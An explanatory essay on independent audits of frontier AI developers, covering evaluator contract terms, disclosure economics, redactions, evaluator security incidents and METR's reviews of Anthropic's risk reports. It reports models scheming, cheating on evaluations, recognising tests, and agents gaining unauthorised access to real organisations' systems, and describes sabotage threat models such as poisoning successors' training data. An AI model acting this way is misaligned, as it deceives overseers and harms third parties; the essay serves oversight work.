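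The public report opens with a statement that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. This gives readers far more information than the redactions alone would. But METR decided what was important, which it acknowledged was a subjective judgement, and it did not mark every place where a company had removed supporting detail.

### OpenAI's contract terms

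In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with the evaluators who test its models before release. The excerpts show how much control the agreements formally gave the company.

Under the first excerpt, an evaluator may use its work for research and academic publication if the use is not commercial, it does not disclose OpenAI's confidential information without advance written permission, and OpenAI approves the text in writing before publication. The excerpt does not limit OpenAI's reasons for refusing or set a deadline for its answer.

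OpenAI seems to have used this power sparingly. It says it reviews reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it points to published work by METR, Apollo and the security company Irregular. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that month, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report. METR had an informal understanding that they would check for confidential material and leave its conclusions about risk alone, and METR changed no conclusions because of their review. But it told readers that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on non-public information, and cautioned them against treating the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

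METR had found that the model posed low risk, so OpenAI had little reason to block anything. Apollo's report on o1 is better evidence that OpenAI lets auditors publish unfavorable findings, because OpenAI approved it even though Apollo found that o1 was capable of basic scheming and sometimes used it as a strategy. Neither case shows what the company would do with a finding serious enough to delay a launch.

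The same excerpt makes the outputs of unreleased models confidential, along with anything the evaluator discovers by using those models. A model counts as unreleased if it isn't public on the date the evaluator proposes to publish. An evaluator who finds a danger two weeks before launch therefore can't warn the public without OpenAI's permission. The definition also covers individual "versions and snapshots". Read literally, this keeps results from an early checkpoint confidential even after the finished model comes out, and evaluators often start on early checkpoints. METR received two checkpoints of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and learned only a week after starting that the second was to be the final one. Results from a model that OpenAI uses only internally stay confidential unless OpenAI permits publication.

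The confidential information described in the second excerpt also includes whatever the evaluator learns about OpenAI's business and technology, the evaluator's own work product, and the terms of the agreement. The usual exceptions apply to information that is already public, that the evaluator already had, or that it rightfully received from someone else.

Secrecy about the terms is a problem for readers even when a report comes out in full. Readers can't judge how much weight to give a favourable report unless they know whether the evaluator could have published an unfavourable one, and under this clause the evaluator needs permission to tell them. OpenAI partly solved the problem by publishing the excerpts, but it calls them illustrative, so they don't show what any particular evaluator signed.

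Under the third excerpt, most confidentiality duties end two years after OpenAI discloses the information. Apollo's list of system cards runs from GPT-4o to GPT-5.6 Sol in slightly less time, so by the time an evaluator could speak freely about a model, several newer ones would probably have replaced it. Trade secrets stay confidential for as long as they remain trade secrets, and a developer could plausibly claim that status for its training methods and the design of its safeguards. The excerpt does not specify who decides whether information qualifies. An evaluator who disagreed with the developer might have to go to court against a company whose cooperation it needs for its next evaluation.

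Two other exceptions allow more. A researcher can publish non-commercial work without approval if the results come from the public version of the model. An evaluator can also disclose what a law or court order requires, although it must try to limit the disclosure and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. These exceptions may not apply to everyone. The third excerpt refers to a "Researcher" and a "Receiving Party", while the first two refer to a "Supplier", so they probably come from different contracts. All three excerpts also predate the agreements of autumn 2026, which have their own publication terms.

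### Terms at other developers

The Future of Life Institute compared the terms of eight developers in late 2025, using published documents and the companies' survey answers. It repeated the comparison in July 2026.

| Developer | Late 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Evaluators may publish after company review and possible redaction; Anthropic also writes its own summary | No change |
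| OpenAI | Evaluators may publish freely on tests they run on the released model; pre-release results need approval; OpenAI has the final say on its system cards | No change, except that OpenAI now adds that some findings stay internal |
| Google DeepMind | Evaluators unnamed; Google's staff rated the severity of what they found and wrote the reports | Names three evaluators; publishes its own high-level summary and has the final say on it |
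| xAI | Evaluators unnamed; they may publish after company review and possible redaction | Not specified |
| Z.ai | Evaluators may publish without approval once the model is out | No outside testing before release |
| Meta | No information | Names eight outside organisations; publication terms not specified |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba | No information | No information |

Each edition covers one flagship model per company, so some changes may reflect how a company handled that model rather than a new policy. Z.ai had the most liberal terms in 2025, but they are of little use if it commissions no tests. xAI told the institute in the 2025 survey that it had commissioned no outside testing, reported later that year that unnamed evaluators had tested Grok 4, and then gave no details in the system card for Grok 4.1.

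The clearest improvement is that Google and Meta now name their evaluators, so readers can look for the evaluators' own accounts. Neither company has promised evaluators the freedom to publish, but Apollo Research, which tested Meta's Muse Spark, reports on its website that the model had the highest rate of evaluation awareness Apollo had observed to date.

### What silence tells a reader

Economists have studied a similar problem, in which a seller knows how good a product is and can either prove it or keep quiet. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes a furnace salesman who shows a customer a chart on which one model has a lower lifetime cost. A sensible customer would wonder what the salesman's other charts show.

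In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that, under ideal conditions, a company can't hide a bad result by not publishing it. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) explains the reasoning, which economists call "unravelling". The company with the best result publishes it. Readers infer that a silent company doesn't have the best result, so the company with the second-best result publishes too, to avoid being mistaken for a worse one. The same reasoning applies to each company in turn. Only the company with the worst result has nothing to gain from publishing, and readers can infer its result from its silence.

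A simple model shows the same thing. Suppose audit scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and every company scoring below some threshold t stays silent. Readers will estimate a silent company's score at t/2, the average of that group. A company that scored just under t can improve its reputation by publishing, so the threshold keeps falling until it reaches 0.

Unravelling stops early if publication is costly, as *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) notes in a review of earlier work. In the simple model, suppose publishing costs a company the equivalent of c points. A company at the threshold score t is indifferent between publishing and staying silent when t − c = t/2, so t = 2c. If c is 0.1, the bottom 20% of companies stay silent. For an AI developer, the costs include staff time and the risk of revealing trade secrets or security details.

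A more important obstacle for AI audits is that readers may not know whether a company has any evidence to disclose. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that unravelling can fail in this situation. *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* (2026) summarises the mechanism as those with bad evidence imitating those with none.

Suppose 100 companies are each audited, 30 of the results are adverse, and the companies block publication of half of those 30. The public sees 85 reports, of which 15 (18%) are adverse, although the true share is 30%. If readers know which companies were audited, they can infer that the 15 without a published report had adverse results, because only adverse reports are missing. But if another 100 companies have never been audited, and readers don't know which companies have, then 115 companies have no published report. Only 15 of them (13%) are hiding an adverse result, and readers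 can't tell which.

In this example, companies that publish nothing are still more likely to have problems than companies that publish. If 30% of the unaudited companies would have had adverse results, the same rate as the audited ones, then 45 of the 115 silent companies (39%) have problems that an audit would report, compared with 18% of the companies that published.

The example simply assumes that companies block half of the adverse reports. In Dye's setting they choose what to hide, and the simple model can show how much. Let p be the share of companies that have had an audit, and suppose that readers know p but not which companies these are. The silent group now contains all the unaudited companies, whose average score would be ½, and the audited ones that scored below t, whose average is t/2. The threshold is where publishing and staying silent are equally good:

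t = [(1 − p) · ½ + p · t · t/2] / [(1 − p) + p · t]

The solution is t = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p)), where p is the share of companies that have had audits and t is the share of those that hide their results. If 75% of companies have had audits, t is 1/3, so the bottom third of audited companies hide their results and make up half of all the companies that publish nothing. If only 36% have had audits, t rises to 0.44. When every company has had one, t falls to 0 and unravelling is complete, meaning that all of them publish. Bad results are therefore easier to hide when audits are rare, as they are for AI developers now.

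Confidentiality makes this worse, because codenames, unnamed evaluators and secret contract terms stop readers from knowing who has had an audit. A developer that hasn't had one also struggles to prove it. According to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), a common theme in the literature is that unravelling, where senders disclose what they have because silence is taken as bad news, fails when the amount of evidence is uncertain and the sender can't prove that it has none.

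Inconclusive tests also make it easier to hide bad results. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the example of a seller whose test sometimes produces no clear result. The seller announces good results and stays silent about bad ones, and buyers can't tell whether silence means a bad result or an inconclusive one. Apollo's statement about Opus 4.6 removed this ambiguity. If evaluators routinely announced when a test was inconclusive, silence would be more suspicious in every other case.

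Full disclosure also depends on an audience that responds to every small improvement in its opinion, according to *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022). A customer often has only two options, to use an AI model or not. If a mediocre audit result and a good one would both lead to a purchase, the company with the good result gains nothing by publishing it, and the company with the mediocre result can withhold it too. Companies also may not know which results their audience wants, since a report that a model is excellent at finding software flaws could attract a security firm but alarm a regulator.

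The theory suggests that disclosing which companies have been audited would help, even if the reports stayed private. An Illinois law, SB 315, goes further. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, it requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028, and to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the full report within 30 days of receiving it. Readers will know which companies owe a report, so they will be able to tell if one is missing. But the audit covers whether a developer has met its obligations under its own safety framework. For tests of a particular model by an evaluator such as METR or Apollo, what is published could still depend on the evaluator's contract.

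## When is there good reason to keep part of a report secret?

The Illinois law will let developers redact the audit reports they publish. Even strong supporters of openness accept that some material should stay out, so the dispute is over which material. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry department (ISED), makes maximum transparency the default, so that readers can judge the quality of an evaluation and other evaluators can repeat it where feasible. Under that default, anyone who wants to remove a passage should be able to explain whom publishing it would harm, for how long, and why a summary would not avoid the harm.

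### Reasons that a summary can usually satisfy

The case for secrecy is clearest for technical detail that would help someone cause mass harm. Publishing a working method for making a pathogen would endanger the general public indefinitely, because nobody can recall a method once it has spread. Readers of an audit rarely need such detail. SecureBio, for example, reported GPT-5.6 Sol's success against DNA-order screening without explaining how the model did it. Brundage and colleagues write that in biology even test questions and answer keys may contain information that should not circulate widely.

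Even a summary may reveal that a model can do something dangerous, which could prompt people to try it. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), METR acknowledged that secrecy about a model's capabilities provides some security through obscurity. It compared dangerous capabilities to newly discovered software flaws, which a responsible finder doesn't announce immediately. This is a reason to delay a summary, but METR still wanted developers to publish a policy on how they would disclose such capabilities.

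An unfixed vulnerability, such as a way past a model's safeguards, endangers the developer's users and anyone an attacker could harm with the model. The danger mostly ends when the developer fixes the flaw, so there is good reason to keep the details secret until then but little reason to do so afterwards. Security researchers often give a software company 90 days to fix a flaw before describing it publicly. Some weaknesses in AI models may take longer to fix, because the developer has to retrain the model, and a trick that works on one company's model may also work on another's. In the meantime, an evaluator can publish how many weaknesses it found, how serious they were and how long it took to find them.

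Test questions lose their value once they are public. Developers may train on them, deliberately or by accident, and later models will then score well without having the ability being tested. This harms the evaluator, who has to write a new test, and everyone who relies on the scores while the old test is in use. The evaluator therefore has to keep the questions secret from the developer as well as the public. Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to view, keep or train on test material without the auditor's consent. They also suggest that auditors add "canary" data, distinctive text that can later reveal whether a model was trained on the test. A report can still describe the tasks, print a few retired questions and give the scores. Readers can't spot badly written questions they haven't seen, so it helps if a second evaluator checks the full set.

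Auditors who read a developer's usage records may see customers' private conversations, source code or passwords. Publishing these would harm the customers, and the harm from publishing a medical history could last for life. Readers seldom need to know who the customers are, so auditors can report how often something happened and paraphrase an example. A paraphrase works less well when the exact wording matters. Whether a model deceived a user may depend on a single sentence, and readers who see only a paraphrase have to accept the auditors' interpretation of it.

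Legal privilege mainly protects the company. In the United States, a company can keep confidential exchanges with its lawyers out of court, but it may lose this protection if it shows them to an outside auditor. That could hurt the company in lawsuits, and the risk lasts as long as somebody could sue. But the Supreme Court held in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) that the privilege covers communications with lawyers, not the underlying facts. An auditor could therefore report that a company released a model before finishing a safety test, without quoting any legal advice about it.

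A company might also run a safety investigation through its lawyers to keep the results secret. Courts don't always accept this. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, because the bank would have commissioned a similar report even without the prospect of a lawsuit.

### Why trade secrets are the hardest case

A trade secret is valuable because rivals don't know it. Publishing one harms the company and its investors for as long as rivals would otherwise have taken to discover it, which could be a few months or many years. These secrets are harder to summarise, because the fact that a rival would value may be the one readers need to judge the risk.

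An auditor might find that an unreleased model has doubled the speed of its developer's research. If the auditor published that figure, rivals would learn how far behind they are and that the developer's approach is worth copying. But anyone worried that AI systems will speed up AI development faster than safety work can follow needs the same figure. If the public version mentions only "a moderate acceleration", readers can't tell whether the increase is 10% or 100%. The auditor could instead publish a range, such as 1.5 to 3 times. Rivals would learn less from it, but readers wouldn't know whether the developer had crossed a threshold in its own safety policy.

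An auditor can sometimes publish what readers need to judge the evidence while keeping commercially sensitive details secret. Evidence from a model's chain of thought, for example, is weaker if the developer trained the model to produce reasoning that looks harmless. Readers need to know whether the developer did that, but they don't need the other details of the training, which a rival would want most.

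Reuters reported in October 2026, citing a person with knowledge of the companies' past dealings, that this overlap has led to arguments and redactions. Developers also fear that an evaluator's staff could take what they learn to a competitor. The fear is reasonable, since the same few organisations examine most of the leading companies. But redacting the public report doesn't reduce that risk, because the evaluator's staff still see the redacted information.

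Sixteen companies promised in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments to be publicly transparent about how they carry out the commitments, unless this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree "disproportionate to the societal benefit" (quoted in Belfield, 2025, *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*). Under this rule, commercial sensitivity alone doesn't justify secrecy. A company could withhold the settings it used to train a model, which reveal almost nothing about danger, but it would need a much better argument for withholding evidence that the model had sabotaged its work. The rule's weakness is that each company judges for itself whether its losses outweigh the benefit to everyone else.

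### What secrecy costs

One drawback of secrecy is that mistakes can go uncorrected. METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, for example, varied enormously depending on how METR scored cheating. If METR had published only the lower figure and kept its scoring rule secret, readers could not have known how much the estimate depended on that rule, or challenged it. An evaluator's own staff may catch some errors, but they share its methods and assumptions.

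Redactions also make it harder to judge how much confidence a conclusion deserves. An auditor's statement that a risk is low might depend on thousands of test runs or on an assurance from the developer's staff, and a reader who can't see the reasoning can't tell which. For this reason, it is usually worse to redact the type of evidence than the evidence itself. For example, the statement "An employee told us this, and we could not check it" reveals very little to the developer's rivals.

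The most damaging effect of allowing secrecy is that a company can pass off an embarrassing finding as a sensitive one. A columnist in the Financial Express accepts that evaluators should not publish instructions for misuse, but distinguishes protecting technical details from protecting a company from embarrassment. The two can be hard to separate in practice. METR (2026) puts developers' internal incidents in the most sensitive of its four categories of data, along with model architectures, training processes and release dates. A release date stops being secret on the day of the release. An account of an internal incident may contain real security details, but it may also show that managers ignored a warning, and redacting the whole account removes both.

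One way to judge whether a passage should be withheld is to ask what an attacker or competitor could do with it. If the answer is nothing, the most likely remaining reason for withholding it is to protect the company's reputation. This check would catch obvious cases but miss an evaluator who softens a report without being told to. In connection with a joint investigation at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research acknowledged that their worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had affected their decisions about drafting and redaction.

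Readers who know that a redaction might hide something embarrassing will be suspicious of every redaction, including those that cover pathogen data. This suspicion also harms developers who have good reasons for secrecy.

### Ways to check a redaction

The simplest safeguard is a reviewer who sees the full text. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic provided the unredacted version and other materials, and METR's published review covered both the redactions and the argument. Brundage and colleagues suggest a variant in which the company publishes a summary and the auditor attests that it is fair. In both cases readers get an informed opinion about material they can't see. But the reviewer can only compare the public version with the full one, which won't reveal a bad result that the developer left out of both. The developer also usually picks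 the reviewer, who may hope for more work.

A public statement about whether the redactions matter takes less effort, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report* includes one. OpenAI told Reuters that its evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions. This is less informative, because the size of a redaction doesn't show how much it matters. Even a minor one can remove the number that the whole conclusion depends on. Readers can't learn from either kind of statement whether the missing material would make them more or less worried, though an evaluator could often add this without revealing anything sensitive.

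Delaying publication makes sense for information that only needs to stay secret for a limited time, such as unfixed flaws and release dates. It works best if the contract sets the publication date in advance, since otherwise the developer can keep asking for more time. Even with a set date, a report delayed by a year can come too late to help customers decide whether to use a model, or officials decide whether to object to its release.

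Developers can also give governments a confidential annex. Under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, companies should share details that are too sensitive to publish with trusted actors, including their home governments. Brundage and colleagues propose several versions of each audit report:

- the company's board and relevant executives, and in some cases regulators, get the full text;
- other employees and relevant government bodies may get a lightly redacted version;
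- everyone else gets a standard summary of the scope, level of assurance and conclusions.

A confidential annex is useful only if the officials who receive it can understand it and act on it. The UK has a large technical institute for this, but most governments don't. A government may also want the model for its own military or intelligence services, which gives it a reason to stay quiet about problems. People in other countries have to trust a foreign government. Each annex also creates another copy of the secret material that a spy could steal.

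METR has argued that developers should tell the public more. Its January 2025 article criticised relying on closed-door testing by a few chosen organisations, because developers can endanger people with models they have never released, and those people deserve to know what the developers are doing about it. The article recommended that developers publish how they will decide whether to build more powerful models, and how they will limit the risks of developing and using models internally. Much of this concerns plans and procedures, which a company can usually describe without revealing how it trains a model. METR did not want developers to share everything, and acknowledged that transparency sometimes conflicts with security. That June, its *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?* set out its views on what information outsiders need to see those risks.

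If the developer and the evaluator can't agree on what to withhold, a neutral party could decide. Brundage and colleagues recommend arbitration, or a ruling by a standard-setting body once one exists. The Financial Express columnist would let an independent reviewer with security expertise decide what to withhold when disclosure could enable harm. Arbitrators need time to learn the subject, and the delay benefits a company facing a damaging report. They would also have to invent a rule for weighing a company's losses against the public's interest, because the word "disproportionate" doesn't provide one.

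The columnist's other suggestion may be more practical. The public version would always include the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for any redactions and a note of any material disagreement. This needs no new institution. It would also make it riskier to hide an embarrassing finding, because the company would have to give a reason in public and the evaluator could object to it.

### Proving something without showing it

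Arms-control negotiators have faced a similar problem for decades. One country wants proof that another is keeping its promises, but the proof may reveal how the other country's weapons work. Brundage and colleagues borrow some of the negotiators' solutions, including low-tech ones such as background checks on auditors and dividing the material so that no single auditor sees all of it. Companies negotiating a merger already use "clean teams", whose members may read the other side's secrets but take no part in decisions where knowing them would create a conflict of interest.

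With a zero-knowledge proof, a company could use cryptography to show auditors that a statement about its private data is true without revealing anything else about the data. For example, it might commit to a digital fingerprint of its model and later prove that the model with that fingerprint passed a particular test. Such proofs can't yet run efficiently on the largest models. They also cover only properties specified beforehand, so they would suit checking a known promise better than searching for unexpected behaviour.

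Secure enclaves, protected areas of a computer chip, can hide the model from the evaluator and the test from the developer at the same time. Anthropic and the UK's AISI have tried this, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

### Evaluators as targets

Evaluators who receive secrets have to protect them. METR uses codenames for unreleased models. According to METR, only the researchers evaluating a model can see its outputs, and they work in a private copy of the analysis code. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock conversations. They learn not to forecast on public prediction markets about topics where they may have inside information, and not to confirm that METR lacks access to a model, because a listener could then work out by elimination which models it does have.

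Staff may not use non-public information to comment on developers, and outside official communications they should avoid sweeping judgements, such as saying that no company is close to some capability. These rules are sensible security, but they keep some of the best-informed people out of part of the public debate.

METR published these rules in February 2026, and the first of two notable security incidents happened the next month. METR reports that a researcher with no access to sensitive material was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. A bug left the server open to the internet for several days, and an attacker stole a key that gave access to public models. Over three weeks, the attacker used credits worth about $600,000. METR was slow to notice, partly because its normal work involves very heavy use and many false error messages. The developer had also supplied the credits free,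 so METR received no bill that would have shown the extra use and could not set a spending limit on the key.

In May, after a tip-off, METR found that attackers were systematically probing its public systems. They seemed to want money and may have been looking for access to the most capable models. METR turned off nearly all its public services while it investigated. During the same period, an independent security researcher reported a bug in METR's public transcript viewer that could expose unpublished data. The viewer's database should have held only non-sensitive material, but METR had accidentally included some outputs from sensitive models. METR had taken the faulty component offline early in the attack, then restored it a few days later without noticing the bug.

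METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information in either case and describes both as near-misses. It has since hired a security lead, moved its public services onto separate systems and added alerts for unusual use of its keys. In both incidents, its written rules were less of a problem than people putting things in the wrong place, on a personal server or in the wrong database, which more rules would not necessarily prevent.

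These incidents give developers a reason to limit what evaluators take away, but a weaker reason to refuse them access, because developers accept similar risks from other outsiders. For example, Fortune (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that a group had gained unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview, partly because a member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor.

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors handle the most sensitive material on the company's premises or on monitored devices, which would leave fewer copies to steal. But a developer who watches the auditors can learn their tests. They therefore call for secure environments that stop the developer from observing or influencing the work. Reuters reported, however, that one measure under discussion in October 2026 was to have company employees observe evaluators.

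### Tests that reached real systems

Audits can also endanger uninvolved people. Tests of hacking ability often run with the model's filters off, so safety depends on containing the test. In mid-2026, several outside tests were not contained well enough.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that AISI ran 122 times with several models. In ten runs, an AI agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could work as a human attacker would, but had not told them how they could use it. It stopped all the runs within about an hour of discovering the problem. It found no real-world harm from the agents' actions, although in several cases only an alert human had prevented it.

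Irregular, which tests models for several developers, confirmed that it had unintentionally given Anthropic's models internet access, according to CyberScoop. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests involving Irregular's environment. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet connection. Neither company knew that this was false until Anthropic reviewed 141,006 past runs in July, although the earliest incident was in April.

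OpenAI (2026) disclosed incidents involving its own models at both AISI and Irregular. It promised to review its rules for outside testing, including when to allow internet access and when a test must stop. ComplexDiscovery notes that a disclosure by Meta also involved Irregular's environments. Disclosures by three developers have therefore involved the same evaluator's environments, which is a risk of having so few evaluators.

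AISI and Anthropic each had to decide what to withhold from their own disclosures. AISI published within about a week of discovering the incident, after first notifying GitHub, the software platform its agents had used. Anthropic published a week after starting its review, before it had reached one of the three affected organisations. To protect them, it named none of them and withheld most of the transcripts, but promised to release more once it could. This secrecy was justified because it protected identifiable victims for a limited time, and Anthropic published a detailed narrative that covered most of what was missing.

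But the transcripts were also the best evidence for a conclusion that favoured Anthropic. The company judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, and readers could not check this. Anthropic later signed an agreement for METR to investigate, initially for eight weeks. The agreement gave METR wide-ranging access to transcripts, including ones from outside the period of the incidents, and allowed Anthropic's employees to share confidential information with it. An outside investigator can therefore test Anthropic's interpretation without exposing the victims, provided it is free to publish its own conclusions.

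## What have outside reviews of companies' risk reports found?

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports five times since October 2025. It has broadly agreed that the risks were low but has often been less convinced by the reasoning. In May 2026, it found that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support the conclusion.

In this kind of audit, the developer writes the argument and the evaluator judges it. Anthropic chooses which dangers to consider, makes claims about them and cites tests, surveys and other evidence. METR reads the text, usually including the passages that Anthropic redacts for the public, and asks about anything that seems weak. It then marks each major claim on three things:

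- **Analytical rigour** is whether the reasoning supports the claim, and whether Anthropic is as confident as it should be.
- **Adequacy of information** is whether Anthropic explains its evidence clearly or leaves gaps it could easily fill.
- **Agreement** is whether METR believes the claim, on evidence from the report or from anywhere else.

METR can therefore accept a conclusion and still reject the argument for it. A mark of "sufficient" for information means only that Anthropic described its evidence clearly, and that evidence can still be weak.

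A reviewer starts from the developer's framing, so it may miss a danger that the developer never considered. An evaluator doing an independent assessment chooses which dangers to examine and gathers the evidence itself, as METR did for its Frontier Risk Report. After its first review, METR acknowledged that its procedure would not work if a developer tried to game it, and said outsiders should also make their own assessments.

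| Anthropic's argument | METR's review | Models covered | METR's main criticism | Does METR agree that the risk is low? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report | 28 October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, already in public use | Overconfidence in tests of the model's alignment | Yes |
| Sabotage report on Opus 4.6 | 12 March 2026 | Released five weeks earlier | Alignment tests possibly weakened by the model's awareness of being tested | Yes |
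| February 2026 report, automated research | 8 May 2026 | Opus 4.6, released three months earlier | Evidence inadequate for the conclusion | Yes, because of other evidence |
| August 2026 report, misalignment | 20 October 2026 | Models as of mid-July | Methodology | Apparently yes |
| August 2026 report, automated research | 5 November 2026 | Models as of mid-July | Public report understated how fast development was accelerating | Yes, but an early warning threshold had plausibly been crossed |

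### The pilot

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed whether the company's deployed models might, on their own initiative, do something that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. The assessment was practice for future obligations under Anthropic's safety policy. They considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors or distorting decisions inside a government. They concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible. Their argument relied on the claims that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during such tasks, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

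METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes two months of questions and revisions. METR saw the unredacted report, a draft review by one of Anthropic's internal teams, and sample data from the company's alignment tests. It also saw the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 was below the company's threshold for dangerous autonomy.

METR also asked Anthropic to complete an "assurance checklist", a list of assumptions that METR needed to make but could not test. For example, METR wanted confirmation that nobody had trained the model to appear less capable than it was, and that METR knew about any unusual feature that would make the model more dangerous. It then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to find out whether their accounts matched. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal messaging system.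 METR had completed one interview when it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is very little evidence, and the checklist answers remain private, but the method is good because several people would have to tell the same story for a false answer to go unnoticed.

The checklist did uncover a mistake in Anthropic's account of how it trained its own model. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought to look harmless. METR asked for details, prompting a check that Anthropic might not otherwise have made. Anthropic found that the pressure might not have been negligible and revised parts of the report.

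METR could not directly verify the estimates Anthropic gave it of how much more "effective compute" had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. Effective compute combines computing power with improvements in algorithms.

Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on its redactions, which were small and covered technical matters such as how the company filters training data. METR found them justified after considering their scope, the reasons given, the balance between Anthropic's interests and the public's, and whether the missing text affected any of METR's disagreements. But one removed passage explained how Anthropic had ruled out a dramatic jump in ability between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, which was important to METR's view. METR recommended a summary, and Anthropic added one.

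An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version lists 3 significant and 9 minor issues, some of them new. The most important remaining disagreement was that METR thought Opus 4 might recognise alignment tests more easily than Anthropic allowed for, which would make good behaviour in the tests weaker evidence than the company suggested. METR still agreed with the conclusion, largely because Opus 4 wasn't capable enough to do much damage.

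### Claude Opus 4.6

By February 2026 that reassurance had weakened because the models had improved. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released six days before it sent METR a draft. METR saw the unredacted text and another draft internal review, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, but it had two main objections to Anthropic's argument. First, it thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the alignment tests, which had also missed some minor misbehaviour that METR knew about. It was therefore "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from such tests. Second, it thought Anthropic had little evidence of what the model could not do. The main evidence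 was a survey of 16 employees, which METR did not expect to detect dangerous new abilities reliably.

Some of METR's doubts came from its own work. While measuring the two models' time horizons, it had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5. The comparison is rough because METR used different infrastructure and checks for the two models. But a reviewer who had read only Anthropic's documents would not have had these figures.

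METR's earlier review of the pilot report also helped it notice an omission. The pilot's conclusion was conditional on no other major AI developer using Claude at scale, since weaker safeguards there might give the model more chances to do harm. Anthropic left this condition out of the new report, and METR wanted it restored.

Anthropic's private answers resolved or weakened several of METR's objections. For instance, Anthropic told METR that its scan of training environments for incentives to seek power had failed on 4% of them. It had also done a basic human check of that 4%, which largely reassured METR. Anthropic also said that one experiment, on the model's skill at carrying out suspicious side tasks unnoticed, had methodological problems and had probably produced too high a score. This made METR slightly less worried about that skill, but slightly more worried that other experiments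 in the report contained undetected mistakes.

Anthropic had redacted five passages, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR thought that publishing them would harm Anthropic somewhat and tell the public little about the risk, although part of one passage could have been published with little harm. It also objected to some labels. One passage labelled "intellectual property" was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and METR thought the "public safety" label should also have mentioned operational security. These complaints are minor, but readers who can't see a passage have only its label to go on. METR assessed only the redactions and did not judge whether the report should have included other material, such as what Anthropic had disclosed only in private answers.

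Anthropic revised its report after seeing METR's first draft, and METR removed two significant issues and six minor ones in the second version of its review. METR also reworded one minor point to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained Opus 4.6.

### May 2026: a conclusion without enough evidence

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report used the survey of 16 employees again, this time to support a much larger claim. One section considered AI systems that do research and development themselves, which could speed up work on dangerous technologies, including more powerful AI. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research. It treated the ability to do so as an early indicator for other fields, and therefore concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research in any field was very low.

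The model had reached the top of the scale on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so those tests could no longer show the limit of its abilities. The company relied mainly on the survey instead. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains why METR thought the results gave little evidence about the level of risk.

The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most sceptical answer respondents could give was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Even if all sixteen had chosen it, the result could not have shown that the chance was very low, because someone who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 1%.

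The result was not unanimous at first either. Three employees said a replacement was likely within three months, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic followed up with these five by direct message, but not with the eleven who had given the reassuring answer, and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. It thought people might find it harder to give a worrying answer in a conversation than on a form.

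The survey's wording could have pushed answers in the same direction. The title named the danger level that Anthropic was trying to rule in or out, and the key table covered abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR was also sceptical more generally that people can judge accurately how much AI helps them, because of its experience running randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity.

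The other main problem was in the argument itself, so a better survey would not have fixed it. Anthropic had tried to show that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research. METR pointed out that AI could speed up research enormously without fully automating it, for example if models wrote all the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results while humans still chose the direction. METR therefore said it was "uncertain" whether ruling out full automation was enough to call the risk low.

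METR thought AI research was probably a good early indicator for other fields, but said Anthropic should have argued for this explicitly. METR did not investigate the question deeply because it lacked expertise in areas such as biological weapons, and it did not review the report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons. SecureBio would be a more natural reviewer for the biological part.

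METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. METR's own tests suggested this, and after months of public use there were no credible reports of the model automating any dangerous field. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's original report.

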